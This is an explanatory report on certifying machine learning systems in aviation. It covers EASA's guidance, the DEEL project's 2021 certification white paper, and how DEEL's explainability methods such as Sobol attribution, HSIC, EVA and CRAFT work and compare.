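Engineers can be sure of the output at every tabulated point without knowing why the network produces it. The guarantee does not automatically extend to values between those points, and it depends on the accuracy of the original table. Most applications, including a camera-based landing aid, have no such table, so they cannot use the method.

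EASA also accepts assurance without explanation in one area, AI-based tools used by approved organisations. In the conference paper, EASA says that such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. For example, if engineers check every crack that an inspection tool reports and also inspect the areas it marks as sound, they do not need to know how the tool finds cracks. If they inspect only the places where it reports cracks, they are relying on it not to miss any elsewhere, and EASA would want the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

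At present, on-board equipment might not gain approval even if engineers check it exhaustively. Christensen and colleagues note that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic. If 120magl is right that the proposed rule excludes systems that could cause a catastrophe, the rule would exclude this collision-avoidance system, even though engineers can check every entry in its table.

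## What is the DEEL project, and what did it say about certification?

In DEEL, companies that build aircraft, trains and cars work with university researchers on machine learning that could be certified. The idea dates from September 2017, according to *DEEL project*, a short history by IRT Saint Exupéry, the Toulouse research institute that started the project. Two Quebec organisations, the aerospace research consortium CRIAQ and the data-science institute IVADO, joined under a first agreement on 6 March 2018.

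According to one history of the project, work on DEEL began in France on 28 September 2018 and in Quebec on 15 May 2019. ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, gives 2020 as the start in Quebec, which may refer to funding. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle au coeur des aéronefs* (September 2020) put Quebec's contribution at 7.5 million Canadian dollars, out of about 40 million internationally.

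IRT Saint Exupéry and ANITI run the French side. ANITI became one of France's four interdisciplinary AI institutes in April 2019, and DEEL became part of it. In Quebec, CRIAQ and IID, Université Laval's institute for data and AI, lead the project with help from IVADO. Five universities take part there, along with Bell Textron, Bombardier, CAE and Thales.

### What the project reports having produced

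According to IRT Saint Exupéry, the first phase ran from 2018 to 2023 with a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. By the project's own count, it produced more than 80 publications, 30% of them in conferences or journals ranked A or A*, along with eight software libraries and over 100 deliveries to industrial partners. The institute does not define "delivery", which could mean anything from a working tool to a short report, and the figures do not show whether any partner has used one in an approved product.

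DEEL's open-source software is easier to check because anyone can download it. It includes Xplique for explaining neural networks, Influenciae for finding influential or faulty training examples, and tools for uncertainty, robustness and unfamiliar inputs. DEEL has also published LARD, a dataset of runway images for landing.

The project puts researchers, data scientists and company engineers in the same place. Companies supply the problems, researchers publish their results, and the partners get tools to try. IRT Saint Exupéry compares this to how large digital companies do research. This arrangement means DEEL's work reflects what certification applicants need, but many of the people judging what certification should require would have to meet those requirements themselves.

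DEEL's second phase in France began in January 2024 and is to last four years. It continues the work on explainability, bias, uncertainty and robustness, and extends earlier results to text and to combinations of text and images. It also covers reinforcement learning and fitting models onto on-board computers. For Quebec, IID describes a second chapter from 2026 to 2031 on robustness, interpretability, reliability and agency. That chapter will also use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many current AI products.

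### Who wrote the white paper

DEEL's main statement on certification is a March 2021 white paper by its certification workgroup, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The paper lists 28 contributors from 11 organisations. The aviation members came from companies such as Airbus, Safran and Thales, from the aerospace research centre ONERA, and from the French defence procurement agency. SNCF represented the railways, and Continental and Renault the car industry.

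No civil aviation authority was a member, although Guillaume Soudain of EASA reviewed the second version. Gabreau also co-wrote Vidot and colleagues' paper on the loss of traceability, and Vidot occasionally took part in the workgroup. The two papers agree on many points, but they are not independent.

Like EASA's first guidance, the white paper covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. It includes systems at every level of criticality but leaves out cybersecurity.

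### From properties to challenges

Existing standards do not cover collecting data or training a model, so the workgroup could not start from a list of certification objectives. Instead, it asked what properties a system based on machine learning should have to be certified, and agreed on eight, which its members considered necessary but not sufficient.

| Property | Meaning | Became a main challenge? |
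|---|---|---|
| Auditability | How far an independent person can examine the development and verification | No |
| Data quality | Freedom from defects, and presence of the desired features | Yes, together with representativeness |
| Explainability | How far people can understand the model's behaviour | Yes |
| Maintainability | Ability to extend a system that still meets its unchanged requirements | No |
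| Resilience | Ability to keep operating after a fault or error | Yes |
| Robustness | Correct function despite abnormal or unknown inputs, and similar responses to similar inputs | Yes |
| Specifiability | How far a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely | Yes |
| Verifiability | Ability to check that an implementation meets its requirements | Yes |

The seventh main challenge, probabilistic assessment, is about relating a model's error rate to the failure rates used in safety analysis.

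The workgroup used three kinds of analysis to identify challenges from the properties. It went through a typical development process and looked for choices that could introduce a fault, such as setting every weight to zero before training. The members had planned to trace each fault to its effect on safety, but training proved too complex and opaque, so they traced the effect on the eight properties instead. The link between safety and those properties, including explainability, therefore rests on the group's judgement.

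The members also looked for certified technology that already poses similar problems. Aircraft depend on modern processors that are so complex that engineers treat them partly as black boxes. Authorities accept these processors because of their long and widespread service, a falling rate of known defects, and tests of the software that runs on them. Processors also have an exactly specified instruction set. A runway detector made for one product has no such service history, and nobody can specify its possible inputs as strictly. Delseny and colleagues therefore conclude that the precedent is hard to apply, which weakens the argument that aviation already tolerates opaque components.

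Kalman filters, which combine noisy measurements into an estimate of position, are a closer match to machine learning because their behaviour also depends on data. A dedicated standard prescribes how to test the ones used in satellite navigation. Copying that approach would require a separate standard for every learned function.

Finally, the workgroup started from techniques with useful properties and asked where it could apply them. For example, each path through a decision tree can serve as a low-level requirement for the software, which restores much of the lost traceability. For small neural networks, mathematical tools can prove that some properties hold for every input in a given range.

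### What the white paper recommends

The white paper ends with open questions and has no formal list of recommendations, but it does argue that certification standards should focus on the properties a trained model must have and should not prescribe a type of model or a way of training it. It also argues that developers should treat training data as part of the specification and require it to be just as correct and complete. It suggests that some of the earlier steps might become unnecessary if engineers can fully prove the most important requirements on the finished component.

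How much engineering rigour helps depends on how the model's error rate compares with the tolerated risk. If the error rate is far higher, better programming won't make the system safe, and the system needs an independent safeguard to filter out the errors. If the two are similar, engineers have to control the model's errors and ordinary design faults together. If the error rate is far lower, Delseny and colleagues consider existing standards enough.

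To make this comparison, engineers must first convert errors per image into failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car's detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, but 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. Engineers would similarly need to estimate how often the learned component in an aircraft system has to give a correct answer.

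Proving a low error rate from the training data is much harder. For a model with a complexity of 10⁵ on the usual theoretical measure, the white paper estimates that keeping the gap between measured and true error to about 10⁻⁵ would take at least 10¹⁵ examples. The white paper calls this approach correct in theory but intractable in practice.

The DEEL white paper accepts that a model could remain a black box if neither the safety assessment nor the component's specification requires explainability. EASA is stricter and expects some development explainability at every AI level.

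### What a good explanation needs

Delseny and colleagues define understanding a system as being able to infer how it will behave without running experiments on it. For example, an engineer understands a runway detector in this sense if they can predict that it will perform poorly in low sun without testing it in those conditions.

An explanation has to balance interpretability and completeness. It is interpretable if the recipient can connect it with ideas they already have, and complete if it describes enough for the recipient's goal. An explanation used to predict the path of a ball, for example, can be complete without general relativity. Completeness covers both precision (the amount of detail) and scope (the conditions in which the explanation is valid).

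For example, the explanation "The detector follows the runway's painted edges" is easy to interpret. It may be precise enough for a pilot, but not for an engineer who wants to predict the size of the error at three kilometres. Both need to know the explanation's scope. If it is valid only in daylight and nobody tells the pilot, it will mislead the pilot on a night approach.

The white paper also draws on the history of expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying explicit if-then rules. Human experts could read and correct every rule, but users still could not follow the programs' decisions because there were so many rules and the way the programs selected them was opaque. Users needed a summary they could explore by asking what, why and how, because restating the rules a program had used did not solve the problem. The symbolic systems covered by EASA's proposed Issue 03 could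 have the same problem.

A trained model's internal features come from a calculation and may not match anything people have a word for, so there may be nothing meaningful to summarise. Delseny and colleagues warn that methods for producing accurate explanations based on the model's real decision are not fully reliable and may not even be feasible.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The white paper distinguishes three groups. Regular users need information that is easy to interpret, with little detail about the processing. Model developers need precision, because they have to validate the relationship between input and output. External entities, mainly regulators, check that the model has the required properties.

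An explanation can serve two purposes in certification, giving the authority confidence in the design and helping the end user operate the system. Delseny and colleagues are cautious about the first purpose because they see no guarantee that anyone can produce a precise and correct explanation of a model. They also note that methods for showing an explanation is correct are still lacking.

They are more specific about use in operation, where the need for explainability depends on how the system shares control with people. They discuss two cases under supervised autonomy, which the table lists separately.

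| Arrangement | Who uses the explanation | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous system | Engineers and investigators, after a failure | The root cause, and in what other conditions the same fault would appear |
| System that can hand over control | The operator, at the handover | The situation, why they must take over, what the system could not solve, and what they can do |
| Supervised system, with time to think | An expert, such as a doctor reviewing a diagnosis | Why the model chose this answer over the alternatives |
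| Supervised system, with seconds to react | A driver ready to intervene | What the system has decided, and which object caused the decision |

At a handover, the operator does not need to know the model's internal logic, and an explanation of it could be counterproductive because it takes time to absorb. Knowing what the fallback is meant to do is more useful. EASA later took a similar view of time-critical situations.

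Delseny and colleagues would like a causal account of how a supervised model reached its decision, but they doubt that anyone can extract one from a neural network. They also repeat an argument from the literature that a sufficiently complete causal model could replace the network. It could not always do so, because it may be too large or too slow to run on an aircraft. In the white paper's own example, collision avoidance, the complete tables of answers take up 2 gigabytes of memory, while the network takes up about 3 megabytes. A complete account that can't run on an aircraft might still be useful for checking a network on the ground.

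The authors briefly consider using explanations as a safety monitor, so that the system would treat any decision it cannot explain as suspect. They think this would be hard to apply. It would also miss a wrong decision that came with a convincing explanation.

They expected safety rules to require more explanation than general transparency rules such as the EU's data protection regulation. So far this looks right for explanations aimed at engineers, since EXP-01 to EXP-03 require more than the AI Act does.

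### How far its influence can be traced

The clearest evidence that the white paper influenced EASA is that EASA cites it on the needs of different users. Five of the eight reasons EASA lists for wanting explanations in development and post-operations also have close counterparts in the white paper: trust, causal relationships between input and output, the boundaries of the model, undesirable bias, and the identification of errors. But Delseny and colleagues attribute their list to many earlier authors, so EASA may have drawn on the same literature. The reasons missing from their list, such as support for investigations, are closer to an authority's own work.

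EASA also influenced the DEEL white paper, which uses the agency's term "learning assurance" and cites its March 2020 report on neural networks. EASA drew its examples of explanation methods from its report with Daedalean, not from DEEL.

DEEL's influence on the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard is harder to assess. Some workgroup members were already on the EUROCAE committee when the white paper came out. Pagetti (2022), a presentation on the workgroup, lists "input" to the SAE and EUROCAE committees among the workgroup's outcomes, apparently as an objective, but does not specify the input. This shows that members participated, but not that any part of the draft standard came from DEEL.

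The later paper *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) proposes arguments for showing that a learned collision-avoidance system conforms to the future standard. The white paper names collision avoidance as one of the workgroup's test cases. The committees' drafts shaped this research, so the paper is not evidence that DEEL influenced them.

### Which challenges have become smaller

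The white paper raises five questions about explainability. EASA's objectives answer some of them, at least in principle, and the experiments with pilots and controllers provide a little evidence on others.

| Question in the white paper | What has changed since 2021 | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| How can operators connect the information with what they already know? | EASA asks for clear and unambiguous explanations, and researchers have tested some displays with professionals | Even an accurate warning colour can give a minor problem too much weight |
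| How much information is necessary and sufficient in the time available? | EASA has objectives on detail and timing | The right amount for a given task, which needs testing with users |
| How far does certification need explainability? | EASA has 19 objectives and a special condition for small aeroplanes | Whether other authorities will ask for as much, and how much each level of criticality requires |
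| When is an explanation acceptable, and how can confidence in it be measured? | EASA requires explanations to be valid | How to show that they are, since EASA gives no means of compliance |
| How can investigators explain an accident? | EASA describes in detail what to record | How to get from the recording to a reliable cause |

There has been the least progress on the fourth question, which affects the others. Even with a perfect recording, an investigator needs a trustworthy method to work out why the model failed, and an authority cannot gain much confidence from an explanation that may be wrong.

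Besides explainability, the white paper called for an index of how well a learned component is working and for ways to detect inputs outside its domain. DEEL has since released software for both, and EASA has set objectives for them. An applicant still has to show that such a tool works on the applicant's own data.

It is still difficult to prove that a dataset represents the operational design domain. The LARD dataset contains more than 17,000 synthetic runway images and over 1,800 annotated pictures from real landings. This makes experiments easier, but the images alone are not enough to determine which conditions the domain should include.

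Pagetti (2023) describes another camera-based test case, a detector that has to distinguish intruding drones from birds. The object may cover no more than 25 pixels. At that size, an attribution map might confirm that the network relied on the right part of the image but could hardly show which features led to the drone classification.

None of this work has yet produced an established approval process. In 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* still stated that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems.

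## How do the explanation methods from DEEL work?

Many of DEEL's explanation methods are in its open-source library, Xplique. The paper *Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 14 attribution methods for images, tables and time series. It also describes tools for feature visualisation (making an image that strongly activates part of a network) and for working with concepts (patterns inside a network that people can recognise). By 2025 the library covered more than 50 research papers, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the library's developers. Many of the methods come from other groups, so an engineer can compare old and new ones on the same model. The library also includes metrics for scoring attribution maps, because different methods often give inconsistent results.

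The developers wrote Xplique for models built with TensorFlow, a machine learning framework. PyPI's *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2* describes a wrapper for models built with PyTorch, another framework, but a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms calls that support partial. An applicant with a PyTorch model should therefore check early that the chosen method works.

### Gradient maps

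The simplest attribution map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Let *f*(*x*) be a network's score for "runway" in an image *x*, and let *x*ᵢ be the brightness of pixel *i*. The map value for that pixel is

| ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ |

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter or darker. A network is a chain of simple operations, so software can use the chain rule to calculate the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass from the output to the image. Training uses the same kind of pass to adjust the weights.

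These maps usually look speckled. A network that replaces negative values with zero is made up of a huge number of linear pieces, and the gradient is the slope of the piece the image lies on. A tiny change in brightness can move the image onto a neighbouring piece with a different slope, so two almost identical video frames can produce quite different maps.

The gradient can also be zero in parts of the image that matter to the model's output. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that gradients often vanish when the score is close to its maximum. Suppose a detector is fully confident if it finds either the left or the right edge of the runway. When both edges are in view, slightly dimming one of them doesn't change the score, so the map is blank at both edges even though the detector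 depends on them.

Xplique includes several older remedies. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the image with added noise. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM weights the activations of a late layer by gradients, which gives a smoother but coarser map.

All of these methods require access to the network's internals. An aircraft manufacturer that buys a sealed component from a supplier may not have that access, and an investigator may not either. Black-box methods only require feeding in images and reading the outputs.

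### Sobol attribution

The obvious black-box method is to cover one region of the image at a time and see how far the score drops. This misses the runway edges in the same way as the gradient, because covering either edge leaves the other one visible. Fel and colleagues instead cover many regions at once, at random, and use a technique from engineering statistics to work out how much each region contributes. The procedure is:

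1. Divide the image into a grid of *d* cells. The paper mostly uses 11 by 11, so *d* = 121.
2. Draw a random number *M*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each cell, and fade the cell towards a fixed colour such as black. At 1 the cell is unchanged, and at 0 it is completely covered.
3. Run the network on the masked image and record the score *Y*.
4. Repeat with other masks, and calculate how much of the variance of *Y* is due to each cell.

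*Y* can be any single number that the network produces. For a runway detector, it could be the predicted horizontal position of one corner, and the map would then show which parts of the image affect the predicted position.

Two quantities, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, describe the contribution of cell *i*. The first-order index measures its effect on its own:

*S*ᵢ = Var( E[*Y* | *M*ᵢ] ) / Var(*Y*)

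Here E[*Y* | *M*ᵢ] is the average score when cell *i* has a given value and all the others vary. The total index also includes every interaction between cell *i* and other cells:

*S*ᵀᵢ = E[ Var(*Y* | *M*₋ᵢ) ] / Var(*Y*)

where *M*₋ᵢ stands for the masks of all cells except *i*. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other cell were fixed.

To see the difference, suppose a detector responds only if both the threshold markings and the centreline are visible. Its output is then *Y* = *M*₁*M*₂, where each mask is 1 if its region is visible and 0 if not. Each region is visible half the time, independently of the other.

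- *Y* is 1 in one case out of four. Its mean is 1/4 and its variance is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16.
- The average of *Y* is 1/2 when the markings are visible and 0 when they are hidden. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, so *S*₁ = (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3.
- With the centreline hidden, *Y* is always 0 and has no variance. With the centreline visible, *Y* equals *M*₁, which has variance 1/4. The average of the two is 1/8, so *S*ᵀ₁ = (1/8) / (3/16) = 2/3.

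The centreline has the same indices by symmetry. The two first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the remaining third comes from the interaction. Both total indices include that third, so they add up to more than 1.

The indices would be exactly the same if either region were enough for a detection. Sobol attribution therefore gives both runway edges the weight that a gradient map does not, but an engineer cannot tell from the indices whether the detector needs both regions or only one. The engineer could find out by covering the regions one at a time. The indices also depend on how the masks are generated. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the product gives indices of 3/7 and 4/7 instead of 1/3 and 2/3. An applicant who submits such maps should therefore record how it generated the masks.

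In practice, the software estimates the indices from a limited number of masks. It draws two sets of *N* masks, *A* and *B*. For each cell *i*, it makes a third set *C*⁽ⁱ⁾ by copying *A* and replacing only the values for that cell with those from *B*. The estimate of the total index is

*Ŝ*ᵀᵢ = Σⱼ ( *f*(*A*ⱼ) − *f*(*C*ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) )² / (2*N V̂*)

where *f*(*A*ⱼ) is the score for the image with mask *j* from set *A*, and *V̂* is the variance of the scores for set *A*. Each pair of images differs only in cell *i*, so any difference in score must come from that cell. Calculating both kinds of index takes *N*(*d* + 2) runs of the network. With *N* = 32 and 121 cells, that is 3,936 runs for one explanation.

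Fel and colleagues compared Sobol attribution with RISE, an older black-box method that averages random masks, weighted by the scores they produce. On the ResNet50 network, Sobol attribution took 6.4 seconds per image and RISE took 13.2, while Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal values, took 0.015. The researchers also measured deletion, which tracks the network's score as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a lower deletion value is better. Across 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, deletion on a version of ResNet50 was 0.121 for Sobol attribution, 0.123 for Integrated Gradients, 0.127 for RISE and 0.235 for removing pixels at random. On the other three networks, Sobol attribution beat RISE but not Integrated Gradients.

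### Measuring dependence with HSIC

Most of the computation goes into the extra set of masks for every cell. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) avoid this by using the same masked images for all cells. They switch each cell fully on or off with equal probability, then use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly the score depends on each cell's state.

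HSIC compares masked images in pairs. If cell *i* matters, two images in which it has the same state should tend to have similar scores. For *p* masked images, the software fills a *p* × *p* table *K* that records whether cell *i* has the same state in each pair, and a second table *L* that records how similar the two scores are. The estimate is then

HSICᵢ = tr(*K H L H*) / (*p* − 1)²

where *H* is a matrix that subtracts averages and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With suitable similarity measures, the true value is zero only if the score is independent of the cell. Changing from one cell to another changes *K* but needs no new runs of the network, so *p* runs are enough for the whole map.

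Novello and colleagues used a 7-by-7 grid and tested the method with 764 and 1,536 runs. The table gives their results for ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Insertion reverses deletion by adding the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Needs access to the network's internals | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Yes | 0.158 | 0.357 | 0.36 |
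| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.138 | 0.386 | 1.02 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | 0.124 | 0.497 | 0.13 |
| RISE | No | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Sobol | No | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| HSIC, 764 runs | No | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 runs | No | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |

HSIC has the best deletion scores and RISE the best insertion score. Novello and colleagues suggest this is because RISE produces more spread-out maps, which do well on insertion, while HSIC's sharper maps do well on deletion. HSIC's clearest advantage is speed. Producing maps for 5,000 frames would take about 80 minutes with the faster version of HSIC, 7 hours with Sobol attribution and 12 hours with RISE, assuming the same hardware and a network of similar size.

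Object detectors are closer to what a landing aid needs, because they report where an object is as well as what it is. Explaining their outputs also takes longer. On YOLOv4, a widely used detector, HSIC took 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 for a version of RISE adapted to detectors. HSIC did better on insertion but worse on deletion. In one image, YOLOv4 had labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the corner. An investigator would want this kind of clue, but one well-chosen image does not show how often the method finds the cause of an error.

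HSIC can also show which regions work together. The software calculates the dependence of the score on two cells jointly and subtracts the value for each cell alone. This is valid only with a particular similarity measure, which the paper derives for on/off masks. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, more than the most important single region, around the eye and forehead, at 8.2. (Novello and colleagues chose images with visible interactions, and not every image has them.)

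A map of HSIC values for single cells can miss an interaction completely. Suppose a detector gives a warning when exactly one of two approach lights is visible. If each light is visible half the time, independently of the other, the chance of a warning is 50% whether or not a given light is visible, so the HSIC value for each light alone is zero. Sobol's total index would be 1 for both. An engineer using HSIC would also have to calculate the interactions. With 49 cells there are 1,176 pairs, but calculating their interactions requires no further runs of the network.

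### Covering every small change with EVA

All these black-box methods test only a sample of the possible masks. With 49 cells that are each on or off, there are more than 500 trillion masks, and 1,536 runs cover almost none of them. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) also warn in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that covering pixels with a fixed colour can bias the result. A grey mask has no effect on a region that is already grey, so a metric or method that relies on such masks will underrate that region's importance. For a runway detector, a black mask over dark asphalt could have the same problem.

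The EVA method covers every image within a set distance of the original, for example every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount. There are too many such images to test one by one, so EVA uses verified perturbation analysis, which calculates limits on the network's output for all of them.

The simplest version passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one step computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives a lowest and highest possible score for each class.

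These limits are safe but can be much too wide. The same arithmetic treats the two terms in *a* − *a* as unrelated, so it puts the result between −0.2 and 0.2, although the result is always zero. More precise techniques track some of the connections between quantities but are harder to use on large networks.

EVA uses the limits to calculate what Fel and colleagues call the adversarial overlap, which is the highest possible score of any other class minus the lowest possible score of the predicted class. The importance of a region *u* is the amount by which this falls when the region may not change:

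EVA(*u*) = overlap(all pixels may change) − overlap(all pixels except those in *u* may change)

Suppose a network classifies an image as a runway. If all pixels may change, the highest possible score for "taxiway" is 0.4 above the lowest possible score for "runway". If the threshold markings are held fixed, the highest "taxiway" score is 0.1 below the lowest "runway" score. The importance of the markings is the reduction in this overlap, 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5. The negative overlap also proves that no allowed change to the rest of the image can turn the answer into "taxiway".

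The proof covers the classification but not the importance score. Both overlaps are upper limits, each too high by an unknown amount, so their difference could be too high or too low. The quality of the limits matters. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, EVA's deletion score improved from 0.148 with the simplest technique for calculating the limits to 0.089 with a combination of three. The best of the ten other methods in the main comparison scored 0.185.

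The main obstacle is scale. A four-megapixel camera image has about 5,000 times as many pixels as an MNIST image, which has 784. For ImageNet photographs, Fel and colleagues had to estimate the limits at a late layer by sampling and then calculate the remaining limits exactly. Sampling loses the guarantee, which is the main reason to use EVA in certification. This approach also takes about 65 seconds per image, compared with 12 for RISE on the same hardware. At present, the full method would suit small networks, such as one that takes a dozen sensor readings, better than a camera-based detector.

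EVA can also explain why the network did not choose a particular alternative. For an image of a 4, it can show where adding or removing a line would bring the network's answer closest to a 9. An investigator could similarly ask which changes to the image would have made a detector reject a false runway.

### From regions to concepts with CRAFT

An attribution map shows which parts of an image mattered to a network's answer. It might highlight the ground beside a runway without showing whether the network responded to grass, a road or the shadow of a tree. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) aims to identify what the network responded to as well as where it appears. In the paper's example, a network labels an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traces this answer to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", which often appear in the network's training images of people shovelling snow.

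The engineer first chooses a set of images to explain, usually all those the network assigned to one class. The set should include misclassified images because the aim is to understand the model rather than how people label images. The software cuts the images into smaller crops, runs each crop through the first part of the network and records the activations at one layer. This gives a table *A* with one row per crop and one column per activation.

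CRAFT then approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

*A* ≈ *U W*ᵀ, with no negative numbers in *U* or *W*

Each column of *W* is a concept, represented as a pattern of activations, and each row of *U* shows how much of each concept a crop contains. For example, if one concept is (1, 1, 0) and another is (0, 0, 1), a crop with activations (2, 2, 3) contains two parts of the first and three parts of the second. Because the entries of *U* and *W* can't be negative, concepts can only add to each other, which tends to produce recognisable parts such as a wheel or a patch of grass.

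The engineer has to name each concept by looking at the crops where it is strongest and deciding what they have in common, which leaves room for error. If the top crops show white stripes on dark asphalt, the concept could be threshold markings or any high-contrast stripes. When a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, where the network may still represent the parts separately.

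A concept that people recognise may have little influence on the output, so CRAFT ranks the concepts by applying Sobol's total index to them instead of to image regions. It randomly reduces the amount of each concept in *U*, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and measures how much the output varies. In tests on more than 100,000 images, this ranking was more faithful than one from an older gradient-based method. CRAFT also helped people predict a network's answers in two out of three tasks.

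Finally, CRAFT can draw a separate attribution map for each concept. This is difficult because the amount of a concept in an image is the solution to an optimisation problem, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. CRAFT calculates the gradient from the conditions that any solution must satisfy. It does most of the computation only once for each set of images. For a new image, it runs the network and solves a small least-squares problem to find how much of each concept the image contains.

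An engineer could use CRAFT to check whether a runway detector relies on a nearby motorway. A detector that outputs positions has no classes to sort images by, so the engineer could use all the frames from one airport, or all those with a large position error. If one of the highest-ranked concepts consists of crops of the motorway, the engineer can then test whether the detector relies on it. If no such concept appears, that is weaker evidence that the detector ignores the motorway, because the factorisation keeps only a limited number of concepts and may have merged the motorway with the runway.

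The result can also vary between runs. The factorisation generally has no unique solution, and the usual algorithm stops at a local optimum. An applicant should therefore repeat the analysis with different starting values and report only the concepts that keep appearing.

### Feature visualisation

While CRAFT shows real crops that contain a concept, feature visualisation creates an artificial image. The software starts with random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the response of a chosen part of the network, changes the pixels slightly to increase that response, and repeats this many times. The target can be a single unit, a group of units or one of CRAFT's concepts.

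Without constraints, this process tends to produce noise that activates the network strongly but means nothing to a person. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a strength and a position. Xplique makes the image more natural by adjusting these waves instead of individual pixels, and by requiring the network to keep responding when the image is slightly transformed. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) goes further by fixing the strengths at values typical of natural photographs and changing only the positions, which prevents fine-grained noise. Even so, people found the images harder to interpret for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, than for two older convolutional networks.

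Engineers could use feature visualisation during development to find out what a part of the network responds to. For example, if an image made for a "threshold marking" unit could equally be a pedestrian crossing, they could test the detector on pictures of crossings near airports. The method would be of little direct use to an investigator, because the image shows what the network responds to in general, not what happened in a particular frame.

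### Newer work on concepts

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) puts CRAFT and similar methods into one framework. It treats finding concepts as dictionary learning, which means finding a set of basic patterns that can be combined to reproduce the data. It treats ranking the concepts as a more general form of attribution. Engineers can therefore replace CRAFT's factorisation with another way of finding concepts and still use the same kinds of ranking and evaluation.

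Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks trained to reproduce the original network's activations from a few concepts at a time. The first half of a sparse autoencoder calculates a score for each concept in a dictionary and sets most of the scores to zero. The second half rebuilds the activations from the remaining scores. The dictionary can contain thousands of concepts, while CRAFT usually looks for a small number in one set of images.

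With so many concepts, stability becomes a bigger problem. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) addresses it by tying concepts to weighted averages of real data points, which keeps them close to data the network has processed. In images of rabbits, this version separated ears, face, body and paws more clearly than an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026, when *Beyond SAEs* (2026) turned to sparse coding in search of more consistent concepts. These papers develop ideas that CRAFT also used, but that alone does not make them DEEL results. The acknowledgements of *Archetypal SAE*, for example, mention funding from OpenAI and several philanthropic organisations.

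For certification, stability matters more than the number of concepts. If an applicant reports that its detector has no motorway concept, but the authority retrains the autoencoder from a different starting point and finds one, the applicant's claim is worth little.

### Language models

Attribution methods need some changes to work on text, because software cannot fade a word towards black as it can a pixel. In the 2021 paper, Fel and colleagues applied Sobol attribution to film reviews by removing words at random. Removing one word at a time gave more faithful results than the Sobol method. Their random masks removed half the words on average, which often destroyed the review's meaning. When they removed far fewer words, the difference between the two methods disappeared. In other applications too, a mask that damages the input too much no longer shows how the model handles realistic inputs.

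*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for explaining language models, from early text classifiers to large generative models. Several of the researchers work at IRT Saint Exupéry, where DEEL began, and one is at Thales Avionics. Poché also worked on Xplique. The library can attribute a model's output to individual words. It can also explain a model through concepts. To do this, it records activations, learns concepts from them, helps the user interpret the concepts and scores the result. Existing libraries rarely cover all of these steps.

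Suppose an airline uses a language model to sort pilots' safety reports by urgency, and the model marks a report of smoke in the cabin as routine. Attribution could show whether the model gave more weight to "no injuries" than to "smoke". Concept analysis over many reports could show whether it marks all calmly worded reports as routine. Either would be better evidence of why the model chose that label than its written justification. But attribution to single words becomes less informative when an answer depends on the relationships among many sentences.

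### Choosing a method

The table matches each method with a question it could help to answer. The last column shows how it is connected to DEEL.

| Method | Question | Connection to DEEL |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Which pixels would affect this output most if they changed slightly? | Older method, available in Xplique |
| Sobol attribution | Which regions does this output depend on, alone or in combination? | Paper credits DEEL |
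| HSIC | Which regions matter in each of several thousand frames, and which pairs work together? | Paper credits DEEL |
| EVA | Could any small change outside this region alter the classification? | Code is in DEEL's public repository |
| CRAFT | What kinds of visual pattern does the model use in these images? | Paper credits DEEL |
| Feature visualisation | What activates this part of the network? | Older method, available in Xplique |
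| Interpreto | Which words or concepts led to this text output? | Shares researchers and a home institute with DEEL |
| Influenciae | Which training examples may have caused this error? | IRT Saint Exupéry lists it as a DEEL library |

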